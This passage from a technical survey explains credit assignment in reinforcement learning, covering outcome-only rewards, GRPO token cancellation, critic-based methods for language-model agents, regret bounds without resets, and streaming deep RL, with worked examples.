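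Single steps are enough because when attempts pass through the same state, what follows that state is interchangeable between them. If the agent that made the records held the key at step 5 in two attempts, it could also have produced the start of one followed by the end of the other. An estimate that fits all these combinations can still be wrong about the rewards before step 5, but only if an opposite error after step 5 cancels it, and the errors then cancel for any policy that passes through the same state.

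Jia and colleagues also consider an agent that can run further attempts from any point and use them to build its own step rewards. Some methods reward each action with its Q-value, the average return that follows it under a reference policy. They prove that this can lead to a worse policy and that rewarding the advantage cannot. Suppose an agent that leaves the key can pick up a jewel at step 11 that earns 5 points at the door, and the reference policy makes both choices at random. The jewel is worth 1 point more than the key. But the Q-values over twelve steps add up to 48 for taking the key and only 35 for waiting for the jewel, because the agent counts the key's 4 points at every step. The advantages add up to 0.75 for the key and 1.75 for the jewel, which gives the correct difference of 1 point.

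### One extra factor of the horizon

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much more data offline learning needs when the records give only total rewards. They assumed that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total over $H$ steps can reach $H$. If the records have good coverage, a learner with only totals needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return. They proved that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With step rewards, the corresponding lower limit is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so they concluded that seeing only totals multiplies the number of attempts needed by a factor of $H$. For attempts of 100 steps, that means about 100 times as many.

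The power of 4 comes from noise in the total. If the total has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the learner's estimate of each step's effect is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ attempts, and over $H$ steps these errors can reduce its reward by about $H\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A score between 0 and $H$ can have a $\sigma$ of order $H$, which makes the loss about $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to reduce the loss to $\varepsilon$. If the noise comes from independent events at each step, like the coin flips, $\sigma$ grows only as $\sqrt{H}$, and the learner needs about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts.

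Ren and Xie's hardest case is a chain with one state per step and two actions, so neither exploration nor an unpredictable environment adds to the difficulty. By the same arithmetic, a learner with step rewards would need only about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts on this chain, so unlabelled reward multiplies the number of attempts by a factor closer to $H^2$ than to $H$. The single factor of $H$ comes from comparing the hardest known cases for each kind of feedback, which are different environments.

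### When the agent has to find its own data

An online agent starts with no records and learns only about what it tries. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that the offline method of fitting step rewards and then planning with them can fail permanently in this setting. In their example, an attempt has two steps, and only the choice between A and B at the second step matters.

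| | First step | Then A | Then B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mistaken estimate | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent with the mistaken estimate chooses B and receives the 0.39 it predicted. It never tries A, so it never observes the total of 0.40 that would reveal the mistake. Records that included A would have corrected the estimate, as would a reward of 0.20 after the first step.

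Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids this trap by choosing the reward estimate and the policy together. Among the combinations that fit the totals so far, it favours those with the highest predicted return. The predicted return is 0.40 under the true rewards and 0.39 under the mistaken ones, so the agent tries A. The algorithm needs at most about $H$ times as many attempts as a comparable method with step rewards.

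The guarantee depends on coverability, the lowest value of $C$ possible with a single set of records for all the policies the agent might use. In the key task it is at most 4, because each step has only two states and two actions. So the need to explore doesn't by itself make learning from outcome rewards require exponentially more experience.

The exponential gap appears when coverability is enormous and step rewards would have given the agent hints. Chen and colleagues construct a task in which the agent picks one of a huge number of directions $a$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and one of them, $v$, is correct. The average rewards at the two steps are

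$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\max(0,\ a\cdot v - b) + a\cdot v + 1\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - a\cdot v\right]$$

where $a\cdot v$ is larger the closer the two directions are, and $b$ is high enough that only the correct direction exceeds it. Each reward on its own tells the agent how close it is. But when they are added together, the hints cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\max(0,\ a\cdot v - b)$$

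With $b = 2/3$, the correct direction has an average total of 7/9, and every other direction has exactly 2/3, however close it is to the correct one. In 100 dimensions, the construction allows more than 600 million directions, and an agent that sees only totals must try them one at a time. An agent that sees the reward for each step can estimate $v$ from the hints, and the number of attempts it needs grows only as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

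This doesn't contradict the offline results, because no set of records can cover 600 million alternatives well. At least one direction appears in no more than one of every 600 million records, so $C$ is at least 600 million and the offline guarantee also requires an exponential number of attempts. If half the recorded attempts used the correct direction, a learner could soon tell from the totals that it was better. The gap also disappears if all the reward arrives at the last step, because the step rewards then add no information to the total.

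### When every step has to succeed

Good coverage isn't enough if the score isn't a sum of rewards for individual steps. Ren and Xie consider attempts that score 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent might face a door with $H$ locks, each of which opens with one of two keys, and learn only whether the door opened. Choosing keys at random opens a door with 20 locks about once in a million attempts. Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even if the records contain the right choice for each lock half the time. If a light on each lock showed whether it had opened, one attempt would reveal the whole combination, because the other key would be the right one wherever the light stayed off.

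This is consistent with the result of Jia and colleagues, even though the records cover each choice well and $C$ is only 2. Their method requires a score that is a sum of rewards for single steps, and here no choice has a fixed value of its own. A designer can turn the score into such a sum by including all earlier choices in the state, so that only the last step earns the reward. But the state at the last lock then has about half a million versions, the records hardly ever contain the right one, and $C$ rises from 2 to about a million.

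*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a related limit for a learner that can generate new attempts but gets only a final score for each. The number of scores it needs grows in proportion to how many times more likely a complete sequence is under the target policy than under the policy that generates the attempts. For the 20 locks, that ratio is also about a million.

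## What training language-model agents shows about the four views

In theory, giving a learner only one score per attempt may hardly slow learning or may make it hopeless, so researchers need experiments to determine whether one score is enough for a real task. Most of the evidence comes from language models, because developers now train many of them using only a final score from a program or another model that checks the result.

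A mathematics problem takes one long response. An agent's attempt consists of turns, and in each turn the model writes a complete message, such as a search query or a command to run some code, and then receives the result. Zhang gives typical lengths for several sets of tasks:

| Task | Turns | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1 | 200–800 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
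| ALFWorld and WebShop, simulated housework and shopping | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| SWE-bench, repairing software | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| OSWorld, operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In one SWE-bench set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If an attempt fails, GRPO penalises every token in it equally.

### Why half the tokens move against their score

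In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. They compared each token's probability before and after a single update that gave equal credit to every token in an attempt. Nearly half the tokens became less likely in a successful attempt or more likely in a failed one, though equal credit should move most tokens the other way. Successful and failed attempts had similar proportions of tokens that became more likely, and the changes were similar in size.

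The explanation is that all tokens share the model's weights, so an update meant for one token also changes others. Let $g_j$ be the slopes of token $j$'s log-probability with respect to the weights, and $A_k$ the advantage of the attempt that contains token $k$. After a small update on $N$ tokens with step size $\eta$, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by about

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} A_k\,(g_j \cdot g_k)$$

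The term with $k = j$ is the token's own contribution, which always has the same sign as its attempt's advantage. The other terms come from the rest of the batch, and together they can outweigh it.

Calculating these products for a whole model is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues used only the weights of the final layer. There, different tokens usually have little effect on each other. Two occurrences of the same token affect each other if the model represents their contexts similarly and was unsure of the token both times. The strength of the effect is roughly proportional to

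$$(1 - \pi_j)(1 - \pi_k)$$

where $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$ are the probabilities the model gave the token in the two places. If both were 50 percent, this factor is 0.25. If both were 99 percent, it is 0.0001.

Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem are correct. GRPO gives the correct ones an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. The word "therefore" appears once in every attempt, while "substitute" appears once in three correct attempts and once in a wrong one. If the update from each occurrence of a word changes the word's probability equally at all its occurrences, the updates for "therefore" add up to $4 - 4 = 0$ and those for "substitute" to $3 - 1 = 2$. "Substitute" therefore becomes more likely even in the wrong attempt, where its advantage was −1.

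Cheng and colleagues call this the cancellation hypothesis. It is the averaging argument applied within a single update, because the same words appear in both good and bad attempts at the same problem.

Three tests support the hypothesis. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on its successful attempts, most of the movement in the wrong direction disappeared, and the update mainly strengthened formatting and stock phrases. When they included the failed attempts, more of the increase went to nouns, verbs and conjunctions.

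A second test measured how removing selected tokens from an update changed the probability of another token. Randomly chosen tokens had raised that probability in about 50 percent of cases, as expected by chance. Other occurrences of the same token, where the model had been unsure, had raised it in 75 percent.

This shows that tokens affect one another, but not that the useful ones become more likely. For the third test, Cheng and colleagues took equal numbers of tokens that had become more likely and less likely. They ran the model repeatedly from just before each token and from just after it, and used the difference in success rate as the token's value. The tokens that had become more likely had a higher average value, in both successful and failed attempts. The averages differed by only thousandths in success probability, which is unsurprising for one token among thousands. The difference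 grew as the number of attempts per problem rose from one to eight.

Cancellation strengthens whatever is more common in a batch's successful attempts than in its failed ones, whether or not it helped. If three of the four correct attempts happened to begin with "Okay" and only one of the wrong ones did, the update would strengthen "Okay" as much as "substitute". More attempts make such coincidences rarer.

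It also needs successes and failures in the same update. When nearly all attempts at a problem succeeded or nearly all failed, the gap in value shrank and sometimes reversed. Common training software worsens this by splitting each batch at random into smaller updates, which separates attempts at the same problem. Cheng and colleagues kept these attempts together and delayed each update until it contained enough successes and failures. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 31.9 to 36.1 percent for the smallest model, from 49.1 to 50.8 for the middle one and from 37.8 to 45.0 for the largest. Part of the largest model's gain came from preventing a collapse in training that had occurred with ordinary batches.

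On mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, a model trained with one score per attempt learns more about individual tokens than you would expect when every token in an attempt gets equal credit. The study didn't include agents that use tools over many turns.

### When a critic can replace the final score

A critic could assign separate credit to each part of a long attempt, but most developers of language models have avoided relying on one. The critic would have to predict from thousands of tokens of unfinished reasoning whether the final answer will be right.

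In 2025, Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's learned critic with direct measurement. Their method, VinePPO, goes back to points within an attempt, has the model finish the attempt several times from each point, and uses the average score as that point's value. Zhang reports that VinePPO beat ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems. This suggested that PPO's weakness was its learned critic, not the idea of crediting parts of an attempt.

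But measuring values this way takes a lot of computation. Suppose an attempt has 23,000 tokens and the model finishes it four more times from every thousandth token. If each run ends at the same total length as the original, the model generates about 1.1 million more tokens, 48 times as many as in the original attempt.

Later methods brought learned critics back, but mainly to supply a baseline to subtract from the final score, so every attempt still had to run to the end. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, tested whether a critic can replace the final score. Their method, AC2, trains a model as follows:

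1. Take a stored attempt at a problem and cut it off at a random point.
2. Generate 16 continuations from that point.
3. If the critic is reliable on this problem, stop each continuation after 10,000 tokens and have the critic score where it ended. Otherwise, let the continuations run to the end and use their real scores.
4. Credit each continuation with its score minus the average of the 16.
5. Train the critic to predict that average from the starting point.

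In terms of generalised advantage estimation, the method uses $\lambda = 0$ on problems where the critic is reliable and $\lambda = 1$ on the others. Stopping after 10,000 tokens, rather than continuing up to the full limit of 50,000, can save a lot of computation.

The critic is the language model itself, prompted to output a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. If the model has already solved the problem, the prompt includes that solution, which makes the critic more accurate. This is a form of hindsight, because the critic uses a successful attempt to evaluate an unfinished one.

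Step 3 depends on a readiness test. Wen and colleagues consider the critic ready for a problem when its average error over the last five training steps is below a threshold, its most recent error on that problem is below a stricter threshold, and the model has found at least one correct solution. On a quarter of the problems that pass, they still run the continuations to the end to check that the critic remains accurate.

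They trained a 4-billion-weight model on about 5,200 Olympiad problems that require written proofs and tested it on 60 others. GRPO's best score was 18.50 percent. AC2 passed that score with 2.5 times less decoding compute (the computation used to generate attempts), because it needed 90 training steps instead of 120 and about half as much decoding per step. AC2's best score was 20.57 percent. The two best scores differ by about 9 of the 420 points available on the test, so the saving in compute is the more striking result.

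Wen and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same kind of restarts from stored attempts, with every continuation running to the end. This version performed much worse than AC2 for the same decoding compute, so the restarts don't explain the gain.

The critic helped only under some conditions. With 2,000-token chunks, the score peaked at 16.62 percent and then fell to 13.57 percent. Wen and colleagues suggest a critic can judge longer stretches of reasoning more accurately. They also tried using the critic on every problem once its average error was low enough. The score fell from 13.56 to 13.10 percent over the next ten steps, while a comparable run that tested the critic on each problem separately reached 15.33 percent. At that point, only 18 percent of problems had passed the test. A critic that is accurate on average can therefore still give the model misleading feedback on many problems.

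Even on problems that passed, the critic wasn't accurate everywhere. When it scored the starting points directly, it missed the true success rate by 0.211 on average. The error fell to 0.065 when Wen and colleagues instead averaged its scores at the ends of the 16 continuations, using the real scores for those that finished early. The later forecast is better to learn from, as in Sutton's board game, because the critic has 10,000 more tokens as input.

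On problems that passed the test, one variant generated a single continuation from each starting point instead of a group. It credited that continuation with the critic's score at the end minus the score at the start, which is the ordinary temporal-difference error. This worked about as well, so comparing several continuations from the same point was unnecessary once the critic was ready.

Preparing the critic still required repeated practice on the same problems. Wen and colleagues call this the method's main limitation, since a model that sees each problem only once can't build a record of the critic's errors on it. They also tested only one small model and one kind of problem.

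### Credit for single turns

For an agent, the turn is a natural unit of credit, since the environment responds only to complete messages. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a critic's predictions in 2,048 attempts by a search agent, with an average of eight turns each. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5 percent of the variation in these predictions. The predictions changed mainly when a new search result came in, and much less while the agent was writing.

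If credit shrinks by 1 percent with every token, practically none reaches back over ten turns of 500 tokens, whereas about 90 percent remains if it shrinks by 1 percent with every turn. Ren and colleagues therefore pass credit back from turn to turn, then adjust it slightly for the tokens within each turn while keeping the turn's average the same. The 89.5 percent describes only the critic's predictions, though, and these can be wrong about which turns mattered.

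Other methods compare turns across attempts instead of using a critic. GiGPO, a method from 2025, groups turns in which the agent saw the same thing and compares the rewards that followed. This can go wrong when the agent's observation leaves out something important. In the key task with a hidden key, an agent with the key and one without it see the same door. GiGPO would compare them directly and attribute the 4-point difference to their actions at the door, when it actually came from step 1.

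Whole-attempt credit doesn't make this mistake, but it includes the luck and errors of every other turn. Researchers at Nankai University, Peking University, JD.com and elsewhere combine the two in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method, GACA, gives turn-level credit more weight when the agent's message was surprising, meaning that the model had assigned its tokens low probabilities. If $c_t$ is the surprise at turn $t$ divided by the average surprise in that attempt, the weight on turn-level credit is

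$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

and the rest goes to whole-attempt credit. An average turn gets a weight of 0.75, and a turn at least twice as surprising as average relies on turn-level credit alone. The reasoning is that a model tends to be unsure where it has several different actions to choose from, and these are the points where the choice may matter.

The most informative results are the researchers' own comparisons on ALFWorld, where a model with 1.5 billion weights carries out household tasks of up to 50 steps:

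| Credit | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.94 |
| Single turns only | 84.60 |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.05 |
| GACA | 96.88 |
| GACA with its weights shuffled within each attempt | 88.54 |

Training with one score per attempt reached 86 percent. Adding turn-level credit in a fixed proportion gained another 7 points, and varying the proportion gained nearly 4 more. Shuffling the weights lost most of the benefit, so it matters which turns get which weights. However, the gain from varying the proportion amounts to about five of the 128 test tasks, and the results come from the best checkpoint of only one trained model of each size. The reported variation comes from testing that checkpoint three times, so it doesn't include differences between training runs.

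Comparisons with other teams' methods are less reliable. GACA's 96.88 percent is 24 points above a published GRPO result of 72.8 percent, but the same study's whole-attempt control also exceeds that GRPO result, by 13 points. Published results for GiGPO on the same tasks and model size range from 86.7 to 93.3 percent, depending on the software version and how much history the agent sees. That spread is three times GACA's 2-point lead over HGPO, the strongest published competitor.

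Two other studies suggest that uncertain choices matter most. Cheng and colleagues found the largest gap in value among the 40 percent of tokens where the model was least sure. Zhang describes CARL, a method that updates an agent only at its most uncertain decisions. It matched full training with 72 percent fewer gradient updates. Uncertainty is only a rough guide, because a model can also be unsure which of two equally good phrasings to use.

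Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, have the agent itself name the turns that mattered. When a search agent's record becomes too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that contained the critical evidence. An agent could abuse this by citing everything, so the method checks the citations against other attempts at the same question:

- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, it gets extra positive credit.
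- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, the method can increase its penalty.
- If both kinds of attempt cite it, it gets no extra credit.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require several searches, this method beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-weight model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-weight model. The test had 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions. On two sets of research tasks, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, the leads were 4.9 and 4.7 points.

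Yin and colleagues assume that each turn contributes to the outcome independently. This assumption fails when a door needs two keys. Suppose two successful attempts cite both keys, while two failed attempts found only the first key and cite it. The first key then gets no extra credit because both groups cite it, even though no attempt could succeed without it.

Restoring an earlier state would make the comparison fairer, since every branch would start with the same keys. Zhang's list of newer methods for agents includes Memory-R2, which groups repeated runs around matching states of the agent's memory, and AT²PO, which calculates credit from a tree of branching attempts. But resetting an agent's environment, such as a browser session or a copy of a software project, can take seconds to minutes. AgentPRM avoids these resets by training a critic with temporal-difference learning, and reports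 eight times better sample efficiency than with values measured by repeated runs.

The whole-policy view has had less of a test here, because the comparisons of evolution strategies with GRPO used only single questions.

### How far the results can be compared

The spread in GiGPO's published scores is one example of a wider problem. Zhang screened 92 records and included 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of these papers, 56 propose a method that directly assigns credit. Twenty-one of those methods deal with reasoning in a single response, 31 mainly with agents and 4 with teams of agents.

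Zhang then checked what 42 of the 56 reported:

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with whole-attempt credit | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit-assignment method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 |
| A figure for the method's extra cost | 21 |
| Results from more than one training run | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all of the 42 papers compare their method with whole-attempt credit, but fewer than half fully match the conditions, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. Many of the reported gains are a few points, and without repeated training it's hard to tell how much of a gain is luck. Zhang therefore doesn't rank the methods. The papers aren't a random sample, so these proportions may differ in the rest of the field.

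Zhang found no paper that systematically compares generating many attempts with crude credit to generating fewer attempts with precise credit on the same budget. Zhang guesses that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as attempts get longer. AC2's saving in compute fits this guess, but it is a single case, and AC2 reduced the compute used per attempt as well as refining the credit.

### Is the signal 100 times weaker over 100 turns?

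Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than with a single turn. Zhang argues that whole-attempt credit gives every action the same random reward, so the total variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of actions.

Whether this is right depends on how the turns affect the result. Suppose one choice raises the chance of success by $\Delta$. A yes-or-no reward has a variance of at most 1/4, however long the attempt is. By the same calculation as for the key task, the agent needs about $4/\Delta^2$ attempts before the difference between the two options is twice its standard error. For a one-turn attempt with $\Delta = 0.5$, that is about 16 attempts. The table shows what can happen with 100 turns.

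| How the 100 turns affect the result | Signal-to-noise ratio | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One choice decides, and it has its own weight | Unchanged | 16 |
| One choice decides, but a single weight controls all 100 choices | 10 times worse | 1,600 |
| Every choice adds an equal share of the 0.5 | 100 times worse | 160,000 |

The first case is like the key task, and the second is like the version with pebbles. Zhang's figure matches the third case. It also matches the second case if the comparison is between variances or numbers of attempts instead of standard deviations.

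A language model lies somewhere between these cases because its turns share billions of weights. Sharing can hurt, but it can also help. If the agent makes the same mistake in many turns, such as searching with overly long queries, the evidence from all of them adds up. No multiplier based on length alone therefore holds in general. Zhang makes a similar correction later in the survey, saying that the variance depends on the baseline, the attempts and how the updates for different actions are correlated.

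Whole-attempt credit failed in some experiments but not all. Zhang cites RAGEN, in which agents trained on one score per attempt kept repeating the same safe actions, a failure called an "echo trap." In ArCHer, PPO with whole-attempt rewards failed to learn tasks with several turns, while a method that also credited single turns succeeded. But GACA's control reached 86 percent on ALFWorld with whole-attempt credit alone.

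### Which results depend on repeatable tasks

All these experiments used tasks that a model could attempt repeatedly, which most of the methods require. The table lists each method's requirements.

| Method | Several attempts at the same task | Restarting partway through |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, including cancellation within a problem | Yes | No |
| VinePPO | No | Yes |
| AC2 | Yes | Yes |
| GACA | Yes | No |
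| Self-Credit | Yes | No |
| Turn-level critic of Ren and colleagues | No | No |

An online agent that encounters each situation once could use only the last of these unchanged. With a reliable critic, it could also use AC2's single-continuation update, which needs only the critic's scores before and after a stretch of work. But it couldn't run AC2's readiness test, which compares the critic's forecast with the average outcome of several continuations from the same point.

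Some updates might still cancel out without repeated attempts, because different tasks share words, actions and weights. If a search command appears equally often in successes and failures on different tasks, some updates would make it more likely and others less likely. But the tasks would also differ in difficulty, and an online agent can't correct for that by comparing attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, so it would again need a critic.

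## Whether an agent can learn from one unrepeated stream of experience

A critic lets an agent learn from situations it meets only once, as long as they resemble earlier ones. But learning comes too late if the agent's first mistake is permanent. Whether credit assignment works without resets therefore depends on how often the agent can try again after a mistake.

### One wrong step

Suppose an agent stands at an open door with two handles. One handle keeps the door open and gives the agent 1 point each time it is used. The other locks the door permanently, after which the agent can earn no more points. This environment has only two states, open and locked, but the agent has no evidence about which handle is which.

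Let $q$ be the probability that the agent tries the left handle first. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret is $qT$ if the left handle locks the door and $(1-q)T$ if the right one does. These add up to $T$, so whatever the agent's algorithm, its expected regret is at least $T/2$ in at least one of the two cases. Prior knowledge reduces the expected regret, but the regret still grows in proportion to $T$. An agent that is correctly 99 percent sure which handle locks the door still has an expected regret of $T/100$.

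The agent sees at once which action locked the door, but it can't use what it has learned, so the difficulty here isn't credit assignment.

Now suppose a caretaker reopens the door after $D$ steps on average. The mistake costs about $D$ points instead of $T$, and the agent never has to repeat it. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to any environment with a finite number of states. They define its diameter as

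$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under policy } \pi\right]$$

Each pair of states has a fastest route from one to the other, and $D$ is the length of the longest such route. If the door never reopens, $D$ is infinite.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, learns from a single path without resets:

1. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and what it paid.
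2. List all the environments that are statistically plausible given these counts.
3. Find the plausible environment that allows the highest average reward, and the best policy for it.
4. Follow that policy until the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state doubles, then start again from step 1.

Assuming the most favourable environment makes the agent explore, as it does in Chen and colleagues' algorithm. UCRL2 assigns credit through its model, which records where each action leads.

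With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)}$$

The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero, even after an unlucky start. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that any algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{DSAT}$, so some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable.

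The repeating key task has 23 states, two actions and a diameter of 22, because an agent that has just left the key needs 11 steps to reach the next one and 11 more to carry it to the door. With $\delta = 0.05$ and the rewards rescaled to the range the theorem requires, it takes about four trillion steps for the guaranteed limit on regret to fall below the regret of never taking the key. With a good setting, GPOMDP needed about 30 cycles to get a usable gradient. The guarantee covers the hardest environments of a given size, so it shows that learning is possible but gives little indication of how long an easy task takes.

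A finite diameter is a weaker requirement than the one behind GPOMDP, which assumes that each policy settles into a single long-run pattern wherever it starts. UCRL2 needs only some policy that leads back. An agent that always leaves the key never holds it, but it could under a different policy. This makes Demski's worry about ergodicity more precise, because the world has to allow recovery but doesn't have to repeat itself whatever the agent does. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that there are few enough states to count, and a robot with a camera doesn't meet either assumption.

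An agent can still learn if the environment changes. If the environment changes up to $\ell - 1$ times and its diameter stays at most $D$, restarting UCRL2 on a suitable schedule keeps regret on the order of $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt{A}$, ignoring logarithms. The bound doubles when there are eight times as many stable periods.

### Learning from each step once

In streaming reinforcement learning, a strict form of online learning, the agent updates its network after every step and then discards the step. Most deep reinforcement learning agents store past steps in a buffer and learn from batches of them. This averages out unusual steps and lets the agent learn from old experience again, but it uses more memory and adds some delay before new experience has any effect.

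Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, tested how much standard methods depend on the buffer. They limited each method to a buffer of a single step, running deep Q-networks on 58 Atari games, and PPO and SAC (another actor-critic method) on 50 simulated control tasks. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, the median score was close to that of random play. Ordinary Q-learning and a basic actor-critic method, both originally designed to learn from a stream, also failed. Small and moderate buffers didn't restore good performance either.

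Their remedy, Stream-X, keeps the temporal-difference error and the eligibility trace, so credit still reaches earlier actions in the usual way. It changes the conditions under which the network learns. The agent rescales its observations and rewards by their running averages and spread, normalises the signals inside the network, and starts with most connections at zero so that one update disturbs less of what it knows. It also limits each update. If $u_t$ is the TD error times a weight's trace, then

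$$v_t = \max(\beta v_{t-1}, |u_t|), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\frac{u_t}{v_t + \varepsilon}$$

where $\beta$ is below 1 and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since $v_t$ is never smaller than $|u_t|$, no weight can move by more than $\alpha$ in one step.

Suppose the usual size of $u_t$ is 1 and a freak event produces a value of 100. An ordinary update would move the weight 100 times as far as usual, with no other samples to average it against. This update moves the weight by about $\alpha$, but it also makes later updates smaller until $v$ decays. With $\beta = 0.9$, $v$ takes about 44 steps to return to 1.

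With one setting per algorithm for all tasks, Stream-X often matched methods with buffers. It also coped better with change. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a floor whose friction switched between 2.0 and 0.02 every 2 million steps, with no signal to the agent. Over ten periods and 60 runs, the streaming agent's average return late in each period was at least as high as on its previous visit to the same floor. SAC learned the first floor well, collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. Old experience from the wrong floor probably contributed at first, but it can't explain why SAC failed even after its buffer had filled with new steps. PPO, with a buffer of only 2,048 steps, didn't collapse but didn't show the same improvement. Elsayed and colleagues leave open how much of the advantage comes from having no buffer rather than from the rest of their method.

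They also trained a physical robot to face a given direction while people moved around the laboratory and day turned to night. The robot had a persistent error after 6 hours and almost none after 10. Another agent learned to play Pong from the game's screen, running on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. Its win rate rose from about 45 percent in the first 50,000 steps of a 500,000-step run to about 97 percent in the last 50,000.

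These agents don't store past experience, but their tasks repeatedly start over. Pong restarts after each game, the laboratory robot reset to a random position every 120 seconds, and the algorithms clear their traces at the end of each episode. The tests show that an agent can learn without stored experience or batches, but not that it can learn without episodes, which the researchers leave to future work.

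Streaming Q-learning also clears its trace whenever the agent deliberately takes an action that doesn't look best. This keeps the results of an experiment from counting for or against earlier choices. In the key task, if the agent has a 10 percent chance of experimenting at each of the ten steps before the door, the trace from step 1 survives in only 35 percent of cycles. In the other cycles, the door's value has to pass back to step 1 through the learned estimates.

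### Work on streaming since 2024

Streaming agents still learn slowly because they see each step only once. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) notes that Stream-X and a similar method solve the stability problem but mostly don't address this slowness. It adds a second learning task that trains the network's internal representation of its observations, so the agent learns more from each observation than it would from the reward alone. With this addition, two streaming algorithms learned faster and reached higher final returns across a range of environments.

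*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the step size by how much the update will change the forecast, rather than the weights. If $\delta$ is the forecast's error and $g$ is the slope of the forecast with respect to the weights, an update of $\alpha\delta g$ with step size $\alpha$ changes the forecast by about $\alpha\delta\|g\|^2$. With $\|g\|^2 = 50$ and a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1, the forecast would move by five times its error and overshoot. To correct a tenth of the error, the agent needs $\alpha = 0.1/50 = 0.002$. The method recalculates the step size in this way for each update, and its results were often comparable to those of methods with buffers.

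A changing step size creates a problem for delayed credit. Suppose it is 0.1 when the agent takes the key and 0.01 when it reaches the door. If the agent multiplies the whole trace by the current step size, a surprise at the door changes the key's value at a tenth of the intended rate. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that the step size has to go into the trace at the time of the action:

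$$z \leftarrow \gamma\lambda z + \alpha_t g_t, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \delta_t z$$

Each action then keeps the step size it had when the agent took it. The algorithms matched or beat other streaming methods, and in most environments they did about as well as PPO or better.

When the agent can't see the key, it also has to learn to remember it. A recurrent network has a memory $h_t$ that depends on the previous memory, the new observation and the weights $w$. Training usually works backwards through stored steps, which a streaming agent doesn't have. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) instead carries forward a table of how the current memory depends on every weight:

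$$\frac{dh_t}{dw} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\,\frac{dh_{t-1}}{dw} + \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}$$

When the agent reaches the door, this table still shows how a change in the weights at step 1 would have changed what the agent remembers now, so the agent can learn to remember the key without having stored step 1. The table becomes slightly out of date because the weights keep changing, but the paper bounds this error. On five memory tasks and a set of control tasks with hidden information, the method was competitive with PPO trained on batches.

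Streaming learning remains harder on physical robots. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) reports that streaming methods had taught robots simple skills from scratch, such as reaching and driving a robot vacuum cleaner, but describes learning to walk on four legs or handle objects this way as inefficient. Adjusting a skill the agent already has is easier.

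### The argument for long streams

Today's language models learned mainly from human text and from examples and preferences supplied by experts. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the next generation of agents to surpass human abilities by learning mostly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They predict that agents "will inhabit streams of experience" (quoted in the essay *AI in the wild*).

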